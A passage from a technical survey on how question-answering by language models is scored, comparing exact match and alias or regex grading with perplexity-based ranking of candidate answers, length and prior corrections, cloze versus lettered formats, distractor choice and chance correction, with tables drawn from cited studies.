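The gain was largest on TriviaQA, where 93% of answers are names of people, places and other entities. On SQuAD, only 32% of the references had aliases. Si and colleagues checked 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and found that 50 were correct on TriviaQA, 48 on Natural Questions and 47 on SQuAD. However, even with the longer lists, exact match still rejected most of the correct answers it had missed before.

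Human grading seems to recover many correct answers that aliases miss. DPR gained 12.3 points when Kamalloo and colleagues regraded its answers, while a system using the same search method gained only 1.5 points from aliases on Natural Questions. The comparison is approximate because the samples and systems differ in other ways, but it fits the finding that different forms of a name caused only 9.3% of exact-match failures.

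Aliases can also be wrong for a particular question. "Everton F.C." is a valid name for the football club, but one question asked for the club's nickname, "the people's club". Si and colleagues found this kind of error mostly when they used aliases to select training passages. In a sample of 50 added SQuAD training examples, 16 were wrong.

Regular expressions can cover more variation than a list of names. Kamalloo and colleagues tested them on 444 questions from CuratedTREC 2002, using the dataset's patterns. Two people judged 1,872 answers from seven systems, and a third settled their disagreements. The patterns underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. Exact match had underestimated it by 23 points on NQ-Open, though with different questions and a different set of systems.

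Apart from the two versions of InstructGPT, the patterns ranked the systems in the same order as people did. Under the patterns, a heavily engineered system from 2002 scored higher than every newer one, but under human grading both versions of InstructGPT beat it, by 1.9 and 2.9 points. Kamalloo and colleagues conclude that patterns can rank systems well and still be too strict.

### The case for text matching

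Text matching is still used because a program can compare millions of strings without calling a model or paying a rater. With human grading, each new system produces answers that nobody has judged before, so people have to keep grading.

Text matching is also reproducible, because the same answers, references and script give the same score years later. By contrast, a language model grader's scores depend on its version and instructions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra judged with 99.6% accuracy under a standard prompt and 83.5% under a longer one. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* warns that a lenient grading prompt can reverse the ranking of methods. Text matching avoids this problem at the grading stage, but its scores still depend heavily on the answering model's prompt, so reproducing a result requires that prompt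 as well as the script.

A third advantage of string comparison is that confident writing does not influence it. InstructGPT, used as a grader, accepted 30 of the 47 unsupported long answers that BEM also struggled with. Exact match (EM) gives such an answer no credit unless the whole string matches a reference. However, *A²Search* (2025) describes the risk that a system allowed to give several answers could raise its EM score by paraphrasing one answer. A grading model that compared meanings led to largely the same conclusions as EM, which suggests that paraphrasing had not distorted the results.

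The most important defence is that a score can be too low and still rank systems correctly. This holds if every system loses about the same number of points, which is most likely when they all answer in the same format. The EfficientQA results support this. Human grading reversed the order of only two of the 28 pairs among the eight systems, and the EM scores in those two pairs differed by 0.1 and 1.4 points.

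Newer work also often finds that string matching underestimates accuracy but ranks systems correctly. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares five ways of using retrieved passages with one small Qwen model. A grading model scored all five between 8.6 and 9.7 points above EM, but EM, F1 and the grading model all ranked them in the same order. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) uses a containment rule, which checks whether the reference appears near the start of the response. The rule underestimated accuracy, especially when the prompt had no examples, but led to the same conclusions about which systems were better.

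*CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, compared automatic scores with human judgement. For questions about text, most of the scores correlated very highly with human judgement when whole systems were compared. The paper attributes this to the large share of names among the answers. For questions about images, the correlation dropped sharply for every score except the one assigned by a language model.

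Sok and colleagues report both EM with aliases and scores from a grading model for 16 models that received solved examples. Averaged over three English datasets, the two measures rank only 5 of the 120 pairs of models differently. In one of those pairs, Gemma-3 12B led Qwen-2.5 14B by 7.4 points under EM, but Qwen scored slightly higher under the grading model.

### Where the defence fails

Comparisons become unreliable when systems write in different styles. *MAGE* (2026) compares methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Prompting a model with eight worked examples produced terse answers and the best EM (55.5) and F1 (70.5). The paper's own method wrote fuller answers and scored 42.5 and 60.3. When a model graded the answers instead, the paper's method scored higher than the worked-example method, 89.5 to 78.5.

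Models given the same prompt can still format their answers differently. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked eight open models to reason through questions about a passage, with no examples in the prompt. On DROP, a dataset with many numerical answers, Gemma 2 9B scored 40.4 under EM and Qwen 2 72B scored 13.9. Qwen scored higher with all three grading models, by 4.5 to 9.8 points. EM marks "93.5%" wrong if the reference answer is "93.5", and "38 years" wrong if it is "38", so a model that habitually adds units can look much weaker than it is.

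A metric that ranks systems well can still score individual answers inaccurately. Ho and colleagues had people label 1,288 answers. The average correlation with those labels was 0.22 for EM and 0.40 for F1, with an F1 of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Kamalloo and colleagues also reported 0.22 for EM, but they compared rankings of whole systems. In *VākQA* (2026), a test with spoken questions in Telugu, EM and F1 also had correlations below 0.5 with human ratings.

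A correct answer receives a token F1 of 0 when it shares no words with the reference. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives the example of "inexpensive" scored against the reference "cheap". Anyone who uses the score to decide which individual answers are wrong, for instance to study a model's errors or to choose training data, would therefore count many correct answers as errors.

Running the test again doesn't help, because the mismatch is systematic. *MAR* (2025) reports a HotpotQA question about what kind of magazines *Woman's Era* and *Naj* are. The reference is "fortnightly women interest magazine", but the system answered "women's interest magazines" in five successive trials and scored zero on EM each time. The paper suggests that F1 would have counted the answer as correct, but under the SQuAD rules the two strings share only the word "interest", so F1 is only 0.29.

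## How candidates are ranked by perplexity

Candidate ranking fixes the wording of the possible answers in advance, so it avoids the wording mismatches that affect text matching. The difficulty is instead in choosing a scoring rule, because a candidate's probability depends partly on its length and on how common its words are.

### From candidates to a choice

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the candidates, which are the reference answer and one or more distractors (wrong answers placed beside it).
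2. Append each candidate to the question, usually after a cue such as "Answer:".
3. Run the model over each of these texts, read off the probabilities of the candidate's tokens and turn their average logarithm into a perplexity.
4. Take the candidate with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, and count the question as correct if that candidate is the reference answer.

Multiple-choice datasets already contain distractors, but for open questions someone has to write them. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions two distractors based on common mistakes. One question asks for the singular values of a matrix A. The correct answer is the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, and one distractor leaves out the square roots.

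Each candidate needs at most one run of the model. Biderman and colleagues point out that a one-token candidate may need none, because the run for a longer candidate already gives the probabilities for the first token after the question. The model's output also shows whether greedy decoding would have produced a candidate word for word, which happens only if each of its tokens was the most probable at its position.

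Splitting the question and the candidate into tokens separately can produce different tokens from splitting the joined text, because many models have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness avoids most of these mismatches by moving any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the candidate.

### Highest mean and highest total

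Perplexity falls as the mean log-probability per token rises, so the candidate with the lowest perplexity is the one with the highest mean log-probability. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces facts from training data to model answers, omits the minus sign and reports exp(mean log-probability), which is 1 divided by the perplexity.

Some evaluators skip the averaging over tokens and choose the candidate with the highest total log-likelihood. The exponential of this total is the probability that a reply sampled at temperature 1 begins with exactly the candidate's text. The mean has no such interpretation, but it reduces the disadvantage of long candidates. If all the candidates have the same number of tokens, both rules give the same ranking.

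Evaluators commonly use four scores. For a question x and a candidate y with m tokens and c characters, they are:

total = log P(y | x)

per-token mean = log P(y | x) / m

per-character mean = log P(y | x) / c

prior-corrected score = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

In the last formula, P(y) is the probability of the candidate without the question. Under each formula, the candidate with the highest score wins. The next table applies all four formulas to the question about the capital of Australia, using invented token counts and log-probabilities.

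| | Sydney | Canberra | Alice Springs, Northern Territory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Characters | 6 | 8 | 33 |
| Total | **−1.6** | −2.0 | −4.2 |
| Per-token mean | −1.60 | −1.00 | **−0.84** |
| Perplexity | 4.95 | 2.72 | **2.32** |
| Per-character mean | −0.267 | −0.250 | **−0.127** |
| Log-probability without the question | −9.0 | −12.0 | −12.5 |
| Prior-corrected score | 7.4 | **10.0** | 8.3 |

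"Sydney" has the highest total, helped by having only one token. As probabilities, the three totals are about 0.20, 0.14 and 0.015.

"Alice Springs, Northern Territory" has the lowest perplexity although it is the least probable of the three. Suppose its first token, "Alice", has a log-probability of −3.4 and each of the other four has −0.2. The model gives "Alice" only a 3% chance of being the first token, but the tokens after it are easy to predict and raise the mean log-probability. Shortened to the two tokens "Alice Springs", the same answer would have a perplexity of 6.05 and rank last. Spelling out a candidate in more detail can therefore lower its perplexity without making it more plausible. The per-character mean has the same weakness here.

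The prior-corrected score compares each candidate's probability given the question with its probability without the question. Adding the question makes "Canberra" about 22,000 times more probable, "Alice Springs, Northern Territory" about 4,000 times and "Sydney" about 1,600 times, so this rule selects "Canberra", the correct answer. With other invented numbers, any of the four rules could be the only one to select the correct answer.

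### Correcting for length

Some rules fall between the total and the mean. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens raised to a power α. Setting α to 0 gives the total, and 1 gives the mean. In the Australian example, "Sydney" wins when α is below about 0.32, "Canberra" between 0.32 and 0.81, and "Alice Springs, Northern Territory" above that. An evaluator who tunes α on the test questions can therefore choose the result.

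*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that scoring by total log-probability tends to penalise long answers, and that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours them. The paper proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which computes each candidate's probability under an explicit prior over answer lengths. This needs no extra model runs, and it showed less length bias than either the total or the length-normalised score across the benchmarks tested.

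The direction of the error also depends on the models. In the study of image questions, both length normalisation and the prior correction raised accuracy when the shorter option was correct and lowered it when the longer one was. Average accuracy rose only slightly or fell, so the corrections mostly moved errors from one group of questions to the other. Oostermeijer found the opposite shift, towards long answers.

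Evaluators who write their own candidates can avoid the problem. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they run at, gives all the candidates for a question the same format and number of tokens (for example, "16-bit"). No length correction then changes the ranking. Names are harder to match in length because each model's vocabulary determines how many tokens they take.

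### Scoring the answer or the whole text

So far, only the candidate's tokens have counted towards its perplexity. The *FAQ* for OpenCompass, another software package for testing models, describes a "ppl" method that instead joins each option to the question, computes the perplexity of each whole sequence and selects the option whose sequence has the lowest.

Without averaging, including the question would make no difference, because it would add the same amount to every candidate's total. The averaging makes the difference, because candidates of different lengths change the number of tokens in the sequence. Let the question have q tokens with a mean log-probability of a, and let the candidate have m tokens with a mean of b. The mean over the whole sequence is

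(qa + mb) / (q + m) = a + (b − a) × m / (q + m)

If the question's tokens are less predictable than the candidate's, b − a is positive. The fraction m / (q + m) grows with m, so the longer of two candidates with equally predictable tokens gets the better score. For example, if a question has 10 tokens with a mean log-probability of −3, and every token in two candidates has a log-probability of −1, both candidates have a perplexity of 2.72 when scored alone. When scored with the question, a candidate of one token has a perplexity of 16.8 and a candidate of five tokens has 10.3. If the question's tokens are more predictable than the candidates', the shorter candidate gets the better score.

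The wording of the question can therefore change which answer has the lowest perplexity, even when the candidates' own probabilities stay the same. The next table gives whole-sequence perplexities for the invented Australian candidates after three versions of a 10-token question.

| Mean log-probability of the question's tokens | Sydney | Canberra | Alice Springs, Northern Territory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
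| −3.0 | 17.7 | 14.4 | **9.8** |
| −0.5 | 1.82 | **1.79** | 1.85 |
| −0.1 | **1.27** | 1.28 | 1.41 |

A longer question does not remove this effect. When q is much larger than m, the whole-sequence ranking is close to a ranking by total log-likelihood plus a bonus for every token in the candidate. The bonus equals the average negative log-probability of the question's tokens, so each extra token improves a candidate's ranking score if it is easier to predict than the question was on average. Solved examples in the prompt can change the bonus because a repeated format makes later text more predictable.

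### What the testing software reports

The EleutherAI harness ranks candidates by the total log-probability of their tokens, excluding the prompt's, rather than by perplexity. It reports the accuracy of this ranking as "acc", and the accuracy after dividing each total by the candidate's length in bytes as "acc_norm". A character in plain English text takes one byte, while an accented letter usually takes two and a Chinese character three. For a third option, "acc_mutual_info", the harness subtracts from each total the candidate's log-probability after an empty prompt or a placeholder such as "Answer:".

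EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that the harness leaves out the per-token mean because that mean depends on how each model splits text into tokens. The same page notes that GPT-3's evaluation used the per-token mean for most tasks and the prior correction for only three datasets, and that the only stated reason for the exception was that it improved the results there. The prior correction takes more compute because it needs an additional run to score the candidate without the question.

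Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has separate functions for the two kinds of perplexity. According to UK AISI's *Perplexity*, "perplexity" scores every token of the prompt, and "target_perplexity" scores only the last ones, which hold the answer. The user can set the number of answer tokens or supply the answer text and let the software count its tokens. If the user does neither, "target_perplexity" scores only the last token, so it would measure only the last piece of "Canberra". To rank candidates, an evaluator has to score each one and compare the results.

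Inspect can average over a dataset by weighting every token equally, so longer texts count for more, or by weighting every text equally. It also recommends sending the text without the markers that separate speakers in a chat, because they distort the probabilities.

A published formula does not always show which calculation produced a result. Raimondi and colleagues ran their mathematics questions through the harness and give a formula that divides by the number of tokens, but the harness's own normalised accuracy divides by bytes. They illustrate why length matters with the options "(0,0)" and "no stationary points", and the ratio of these options' lengths can differ considerably between tokens and bytes. The closed models in the same comparison gave no access to probabilities, so they were given the numbered options and wrote down a choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9% this way, and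 the best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4% by ranking. Because the procedures differ, the 1.5-point gap is weak evidence about which model is better at mathematics.

### Hiding or showing the other options

The prompt can also change the ranking. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, distinguish three formats:

- In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:". The evaluator scores each full answer text as a continuation, and the model never sees the other options.
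- In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options with letters, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters alone.
- In the hybrid format, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the evaluator scores the full answer texts.

Cloze scoring is closest to asking a free-form question because the prompt doesn't show the possible answers, so their order doesn't matter either. But its results depend on the answers' length and wording, so it needs one of the corrections described above.

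Lettered scoring makes every candidate equally short, and one run of the model scores them all. OpenCompass offers it as "clp" but rarely uses it, because a space before or after a letter can change the token and make the result unreliable. To address this, *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) adds together the probabilities of each letter with and without a leading space.

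The model also has to connect a letter with the option beside it, which weaker models often fail to do. Biderman and colleagues tested five base models in both formats on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Nearly all the questions have four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Cloze, % correct | Lettered, % correct |
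|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

GPT-NeoX and Falcon scored near chance with letters, although their cloze scores show that they had some relevant knowledge. Mistral and Mixtral scored more than 20 points higher with letters than with cloze scoring, and Mistral's lead over Falcon grew from 10 points to 46. Seeing the options may help a capable model compare them, but it also makes the task less like answering from memory.

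### Competition between surface forms

In cloze scoring, a correct candidate can score badly because of its length, but also because the model gives more probability to other wordings of the same answer. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are also correct and far more common.

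"Whirlpool bath" and "Bathtub" are surface forms of the same answer. The probabilities of all wordings cannot add up to more than 1, so probability assigned to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath". If only "Whirlpool bath" is listed as an option, it can therefore score lower than "Puddle" even when the correct answers are more probable in total. Similarly, a model that correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America may rank "Canada" higher if the option is written as "U.S. of A."

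Averaging over tokens does not solve this, because a rare wording can have a low probability at any length. Holtzman and colleagues instead use a version of the prior-corrected score. They found that estimates of P(y) with no context at all varied wildly, so they compute it after a short phrase d that is typical of the task, such as "? the answer is:". The score becomes

log P(y | x) − log P(y | d)

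A rare wording has a low probability after both texts, so its rarity largely cancels out.

Holtzman and colleagues compared this correction with the total and the per-token mean on 16 test sets, using eight models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families and no solved examples. Depending on the model, the correction was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the test sets. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on five of these test sets.

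| Test set | Total | Per-token mean | Corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | **58.0** |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | **66.7** |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | **89.2** |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | **73.5** | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6 | **77.2** | 53.5 |

The correction nearly doubled the model's apparent score on OpenBookQA compared with the total, but it lowered the HellaSwag score by 24 points compared with the mean. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag depends more on whether an ending is coherent in itself, information that the correction partly removes. Many correct answers on ARC-Easy are stock phrases, such as a textbook explanation of how clouds form, so their high probability without the question is a useful clue.

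The per-token mean often helps, perhaps because dividing by length roughly corrects for how probable each candidate is without the question. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens that occur about equally often, so the number of tokens in a candidate may be a rough measure of how improbable it is on its own.

### Does competition explain the gains?

An increase in accuracy does not prove that competing wordings caused the errors. Holtzman and colleagues tested whether they did by reversing the questions in COPA. One question begins "The man broke his toe because" and offers "he got a hole in his sock" and "he dropped a hammer on his foot". In the reversed version, each option comes first, followed by "so", and the evaluator scores "the man broke his toe" after each. The scored text is the same for both options, so its length and wording cannot favour either one, and the total, the mean and the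 corrected score must all select the same option.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that reversing the questions works about as well as using their correction on the original questions, and on average a little better. Their reported accuracies do not support the claim that it is better on average. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy is 72.7% for the reversed questions, 74.8% for the correction and 71.9% for the plain total on the original questions. Reversal therefore recovered only about a quarter of the correction's gain. Competition could still be the cause, since reversing the sentences may make them harder in other ways, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

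*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows how to put an upper bound on the effect of competition from unlisted wordings. Subtracting the listed candidates' total probability from 1 gives the most probability that unlisted wordings could have taken. If this is smaller than the gap between the two leading candidates, competition cannot have changed the choice.

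In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" to at most 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still win. In the Australian example, the three candidates' probabilities total only 0.35, and "Sydney" leads "Canberra" by 0.07. Other wordings of "Canberra" could easily make up that gap, although the remaining 0.65 might also belong to other wrong answers.

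Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the combined probability of the answer options for six models on three multiple-choice datasets. Listing the options in the prompt raised this probability sharply, and with lettered options and one solved example it came close to 100% for every model. If competition had been the main cause of errors, accuracy should have risen as well. It did for the instruction-tuned models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the options were left out of the prompt, even though the options' combined probability was lowest then.

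The prior correction improved accuracy whenever the options were hidden, as in the original results, but it generally lowered the accuracy of FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the strongest models tested. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the options and applying a correction for base models, and using lettered scoring with no correction for instruction-tuned models. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, so the advice may not apply to newer base models. Mistral-7B, for example, did much better with letters.

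The correction also introduces a bias of its own. By Bayes' rule,

log P(y | x) − log P(y) = log P(x | y) − log P(x)

and P(x) is the same for every candidate. The prior-corrected score therefore selects the answer that makes the question most probable. An answer that fits many questions has to divide its probability among them, so each one receives a small share. "Sydney" might lose points on a question about Australia's largest city simply because it is also the answer to so many others. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this as replacing competition between wordings with competition between questions.

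### One compressed model, four results

Abbas and colleagues show how much the scoring rule can affect an experiment's conclusion. They studied quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. In one test, they compared the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small instruction-tuned model, at 16 and 4 bits on 2,000 questions from HaluEval, each with a correct answer and an invented one.

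| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy at 4 bits, in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---:|---|
| Cloze, per-token mean (lowest perplexity) | +9.8 | yes |
| Cloze, total | +0.8 | no |
| Lettered, options in the dataset's order | −13.6 | yes |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 | yes |

Each row used the same model, questions and compression. A researcher who used only perplexity would report that compression made the model better at recognising invented answers, but one who used lettered scoring would report serious damage.

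Part of the difference between the lettered results comes from the order of the options. The dataset always lists the correct answer first, so a model that tends to choose the first option gets a high score. SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model in the study, scored 97.5% in this order and 0.5% when the order was reversed. Its cloze accuracy was 47.6%, close to guessing. After compression to 4 bits, five of the eight models tested chose the first option more often and three chose it less often.

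The position of the options does not fully explain why cloze and lettered scoring disagree. Abbas and colleagues compared 64 changes in accuracy under the two methods, across models, compression levels and question sets, and found a correlation of only 0.10. If both methods had measured the same effect, random error would still have limited the correlation to about 0.77. Averaging the lettered scores over all rotations of the options, so that each option appeared once in every position, raised the correlation only to 0.13.

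The two cloze rules correlated much better, at 0.60 against a limit of 0.62, but they still differed on individual results. Of the ten changes that were significant under the per-token mean, only one was also significant in the same direction under both the total and the prior-corrected score.

All eight models have fewer than two billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to the choice of rule. For small models, Abbas and colleagues recommend using cloze scoring with more than one normalisation and accepting an effect only if the normalisations agree on its direction and significance. They also advise saving the raw score of every option, because the chosen option alone is not enough to apply another rule later.

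## What changes when ranking replaces text matching

An evaluator can rank candidate answers to the same questions by the model's perplexity instead of grading what the model writes. The model usually scores higher this way, partly because ranking removes the penalties of text matching. To get the question about Australia's capital right, the model only has to assign "Canberra" a lower perplexity than the distractors, however it would have worded its own reply.

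Ranking is also easier than answering a free-form question, because the list always contains the correct answer and the model never has to produce it unaided. Random guessing among k candidates gets 1/k of the questions right on average, or 25% with four candidates, whereas a random string would almost never match "Canberra".

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses evenly among k candidates on the other questions. Its expected accuracy is

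accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k

Solving for s gives the standard chance correction:

s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Corrected for chance, an accuracy of 50% with four candidates becomes (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 33%. A corrected score of 0 means chance level, and a negative score means the model picks distractors more often than random guessing would.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* applies this correction because some of its question formats have two options and others have three. An accuracy of 60% becomes 20% with two options and 40% with three, so averaging the raw figures would mix two scales. The correction also increases sampling error, doubling it when there are two options.

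An EM of 30% and a four-way ranking accuracy of 50% are not comparable, because guessing gets 25% on four-way ranking but almost nothing on EM, except on yes-or-no questions. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 30% and 33%, but they still measure different things. EM marks correct answers wrong if their wording differs from the reference, as InstructGPT's results showed.

Ranking rewards partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and guesses between the other two, scores 50% without knowing any of the answers. The correction for guessing lowers this to 33% because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all four options. If one model scores 30% on EM and another scores 50% on ranking, the scores don't show which model knows more.

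### How much the options help

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six commercial models on the same news questions from a single day, with and without answer options, giving 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options. Without them, it was between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three language models graded the answers.

Those graders could accept different wordings, and the chatbots wrote replies in both conditions, so the gap of about 16 points comes mainly from the options rather than from strict text matching or the use of probabilities. Random guessing alone cannot explain the gap. Guessing on every question they failed without options would have gained the models about 7 points with four options per question and at most 15 with two. The options must also have helped them recognise the answer or rule out alternatives.

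GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, lost 22 points without options, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 11. The options brought the models' scores closer together without changing their order, which was the same under all three graders.

### Choosing the distractors

The correct answer must outscore the strongest distractor, so the choice of distractors largely determines how hard the test is. The table adds to the invented figures for the Australian question. Each row ranks "Canberra", with a total log-probability of −2.0, against two distractors.

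| Source of distractors | Distractors and their total log-probabilities | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers from the dataset | "1969" (−14.0), "Charles Darwin" (−15.0) | Canberra |
| Answers of the same type | "Vienna" (−8.0), "Nairobi" (−9.0) | Canberra |
| The model's own wrong answers | "Sydney" (−1.6), "Melbourne" (−2.9) | Sydney |

The model and its probabilities are the same in every row. Random distractors test little more than whether the model ranks a place name first. Capitals of other countries test whether it can identify Australia's capital, and the model's own wrong answers test whether it ranks the correct answer above its likeliest mistakes. Chance is 33% in all three cases, so the chance correction cannot account for the difference.

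In cloze scoring, the model never sees the other options, so adding a distractor leaves the existing scores unchanged. The added distractor can lower accuracy but never raise it, so leaving out plausible wrong answers makes the test easier. If the candidates included every possible reply, ranking by total log-probability would select the model's most probable reply, and the list would no longer help the model.

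To use the model's own mistakes as distractors, someone first has to grade its free-form answers, which brings back the problem that ranking was meant to avoid. If a text-matching program rejects "Canberra, ACT", that correct answer could become a distractor. The method also gives each model a different test, unless all models share the same pool of mistakes.

To check their questions, Raimondi and colleagues looked for ones on which several models chose the same wrong option. Such agreement could mean that the distractor was effective, the question was ambiguous or the answer key was wrong. The professors who wrote the questions reviewed the suspicious cases and corrected or removed the faulty questions.

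### Ranking without the question

If the distractors are poor, a model may find the correct answer without the question. To test this, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ranked the candidates by perplexity with the question and then without it (the "answer-only" baseline). The table shows the results for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the answer-only score's margin over chance as a share of the margin with the question included.

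| Test set | Chance, % | Answer only, % | With the question, % | Share of margin over chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 59% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 18% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 4% |

On PIQA, Gopher's answer-only score came within 7.3 points of its full score of 80.5%, so it could find most of the right solutions without knowing the task. Someone who saw only the full score might credit the model with connecting tasks to solutions. On WinoGrande, by contrast, the answer-only score was close to chance.

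HellaSwag filtered out distractors that were easy to detect, yet Gopher still scored far above chance without seeing the context. A 44-million-parameter version of Gopher scored only 25.8% on the same answer-only test. Distractors that work against small models may therefore fail against larger ones.

A model can get a high answer-only score without relying on a flaw in the dataset. In PIQA, for example, the correct solution may describe a sensible procedure and the distractor an impossible one, and telling them apart takes some practical knowledge. But it doesn't require knowing which solution fits a given task, so Hoffmann and colleagues recommend judging commonsense reasoning by the difference between the scores with and without the question. The problem extends beyond their four datasets, since Chandak and colleagues found that models can often answer popular multiple-choice questions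 from the choices alone.

### Matching a written answer to an option

Some evaluations let the model write an answer and then look for the closest option. *Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* (Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha, 2023) used A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images with four options each, to compare this method with ranking. The older method used GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers, to find the option most similar in meaning to the written answer. The new one ranked the options by their perplexity given the image and question.

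They tested OFA, a model that processes images and text, before and after further training on such questions. They also tested UMAE, their own version, trained to produce both answers and explanations. The last column shows scores from comparing the written answers directly with the dataset's reference answers, without using the options.

| Model | GloVe similarity, % | Lowest perplexity, % | Written answers, % |
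|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OFA, no further training | 56.19 | 24.54 | 48.09 |
| OFA, further trained | 65.30 | 74.32 | 63.00 |
| UMAE | 65.67 | 74.59 | 63.29 |

Ranking the options by perplexity raised the scores of the two further-trained models by about 9 points. Both methods chose from the same four options, so random guessing doesn't explain the gain. The original OFA, however, scored at chance level with perplexity ranking, though its written answers were often correct. Further training may have made the prompts and the wording of the answers more familiar to the models, so that the probabilities depended more on content.

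Unlike GloVe similarity, which starts from the answer the model wrote, perplexity ranking does not use that answer, so it could mark a question correct even though the model wrote something wrong. Its higher scores therefore do not show that it identifies the model's answer more accurately.

### How often ranked and written choices agree

*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) tested whether models choose the same answer when their options are ranked as when they write a reply. The study gave ten open models multiple-choice questions and ranked the options by the probability of each letter and, separately, by the probability of each full option. It also recorded which option each model chose in a written reply. The next table shows the percentage of questions on which the ranked choice matched the written one. MMLU consists of exam questions, TruthfulQA of questions that tend to elicit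 false answers, and Belebele of reading-comprehension questions.

| Model | MMLU, letter / full option | TruthfulQA, letter / full option | Belebele, letter / full option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 69.3 / 26.5 | 26.4 / 24.7 | 66.3 / 69.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 81.4 / 53.9 | 82.9 / 26.4 | 81.6 / 63.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 84.5 / 71.6 | 78.1 / 59.5 | 93.4 / 79.6 |

For LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU, the choice made by ranking the full options matched the choice in the model's written reply only slightly more than 25% of the time. With four options, two unrelated random choices would agree 25% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from interpreting the replies, because a base model does not always state a clear choice.

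On MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.6% when Lyu and colleagues ranked the full answer options and 32.6% when the model wrote its own replies. The two methods chose the same option on at most 26.5% of the questions, so both can be correct on no more than that share. Therefore, on at least 15.1% of the questions, ranking found the correct option but the written reply did not.

Ranking does not always raise the score. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-2-7B-chat got 60.5% with written replies, 55.7% with ranking the option letters and 27.0% with ranking the full options. Ranked and written choices usually agreed more for the instruction-tuned models than for the base models. One exception was Mistral-7B on MMLU, where instruction tuning lowered agreement under both ranking methods.

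### The same comparison with pronouns

In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a narrower task with newer models. They tested whether six models use the right pronoun for a person after a text has introduced it. For ranking, they filled a blank in a sentence with forms of "he", "she", "they" and "xe" (a newer gender-neutral pronoun) and took the version with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. For generation, they let the model continue the text and took the first pronoun it wrote.

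The two methods gave conflicting verdicts in 20.2% of cases overall and 24.2% when the person's pronoun was "xe". Agreement in about 80% of cases can arise by chance, since two unrelated methods that each mark 90% of cases correct would agree 82% of the time. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also report a correlation that is 0 when the verdicts are unrelated and 1 when they always match. This correlation was close to 0 for most models and pronouns on MISGENDERED, a dataset of prewritten sentences.

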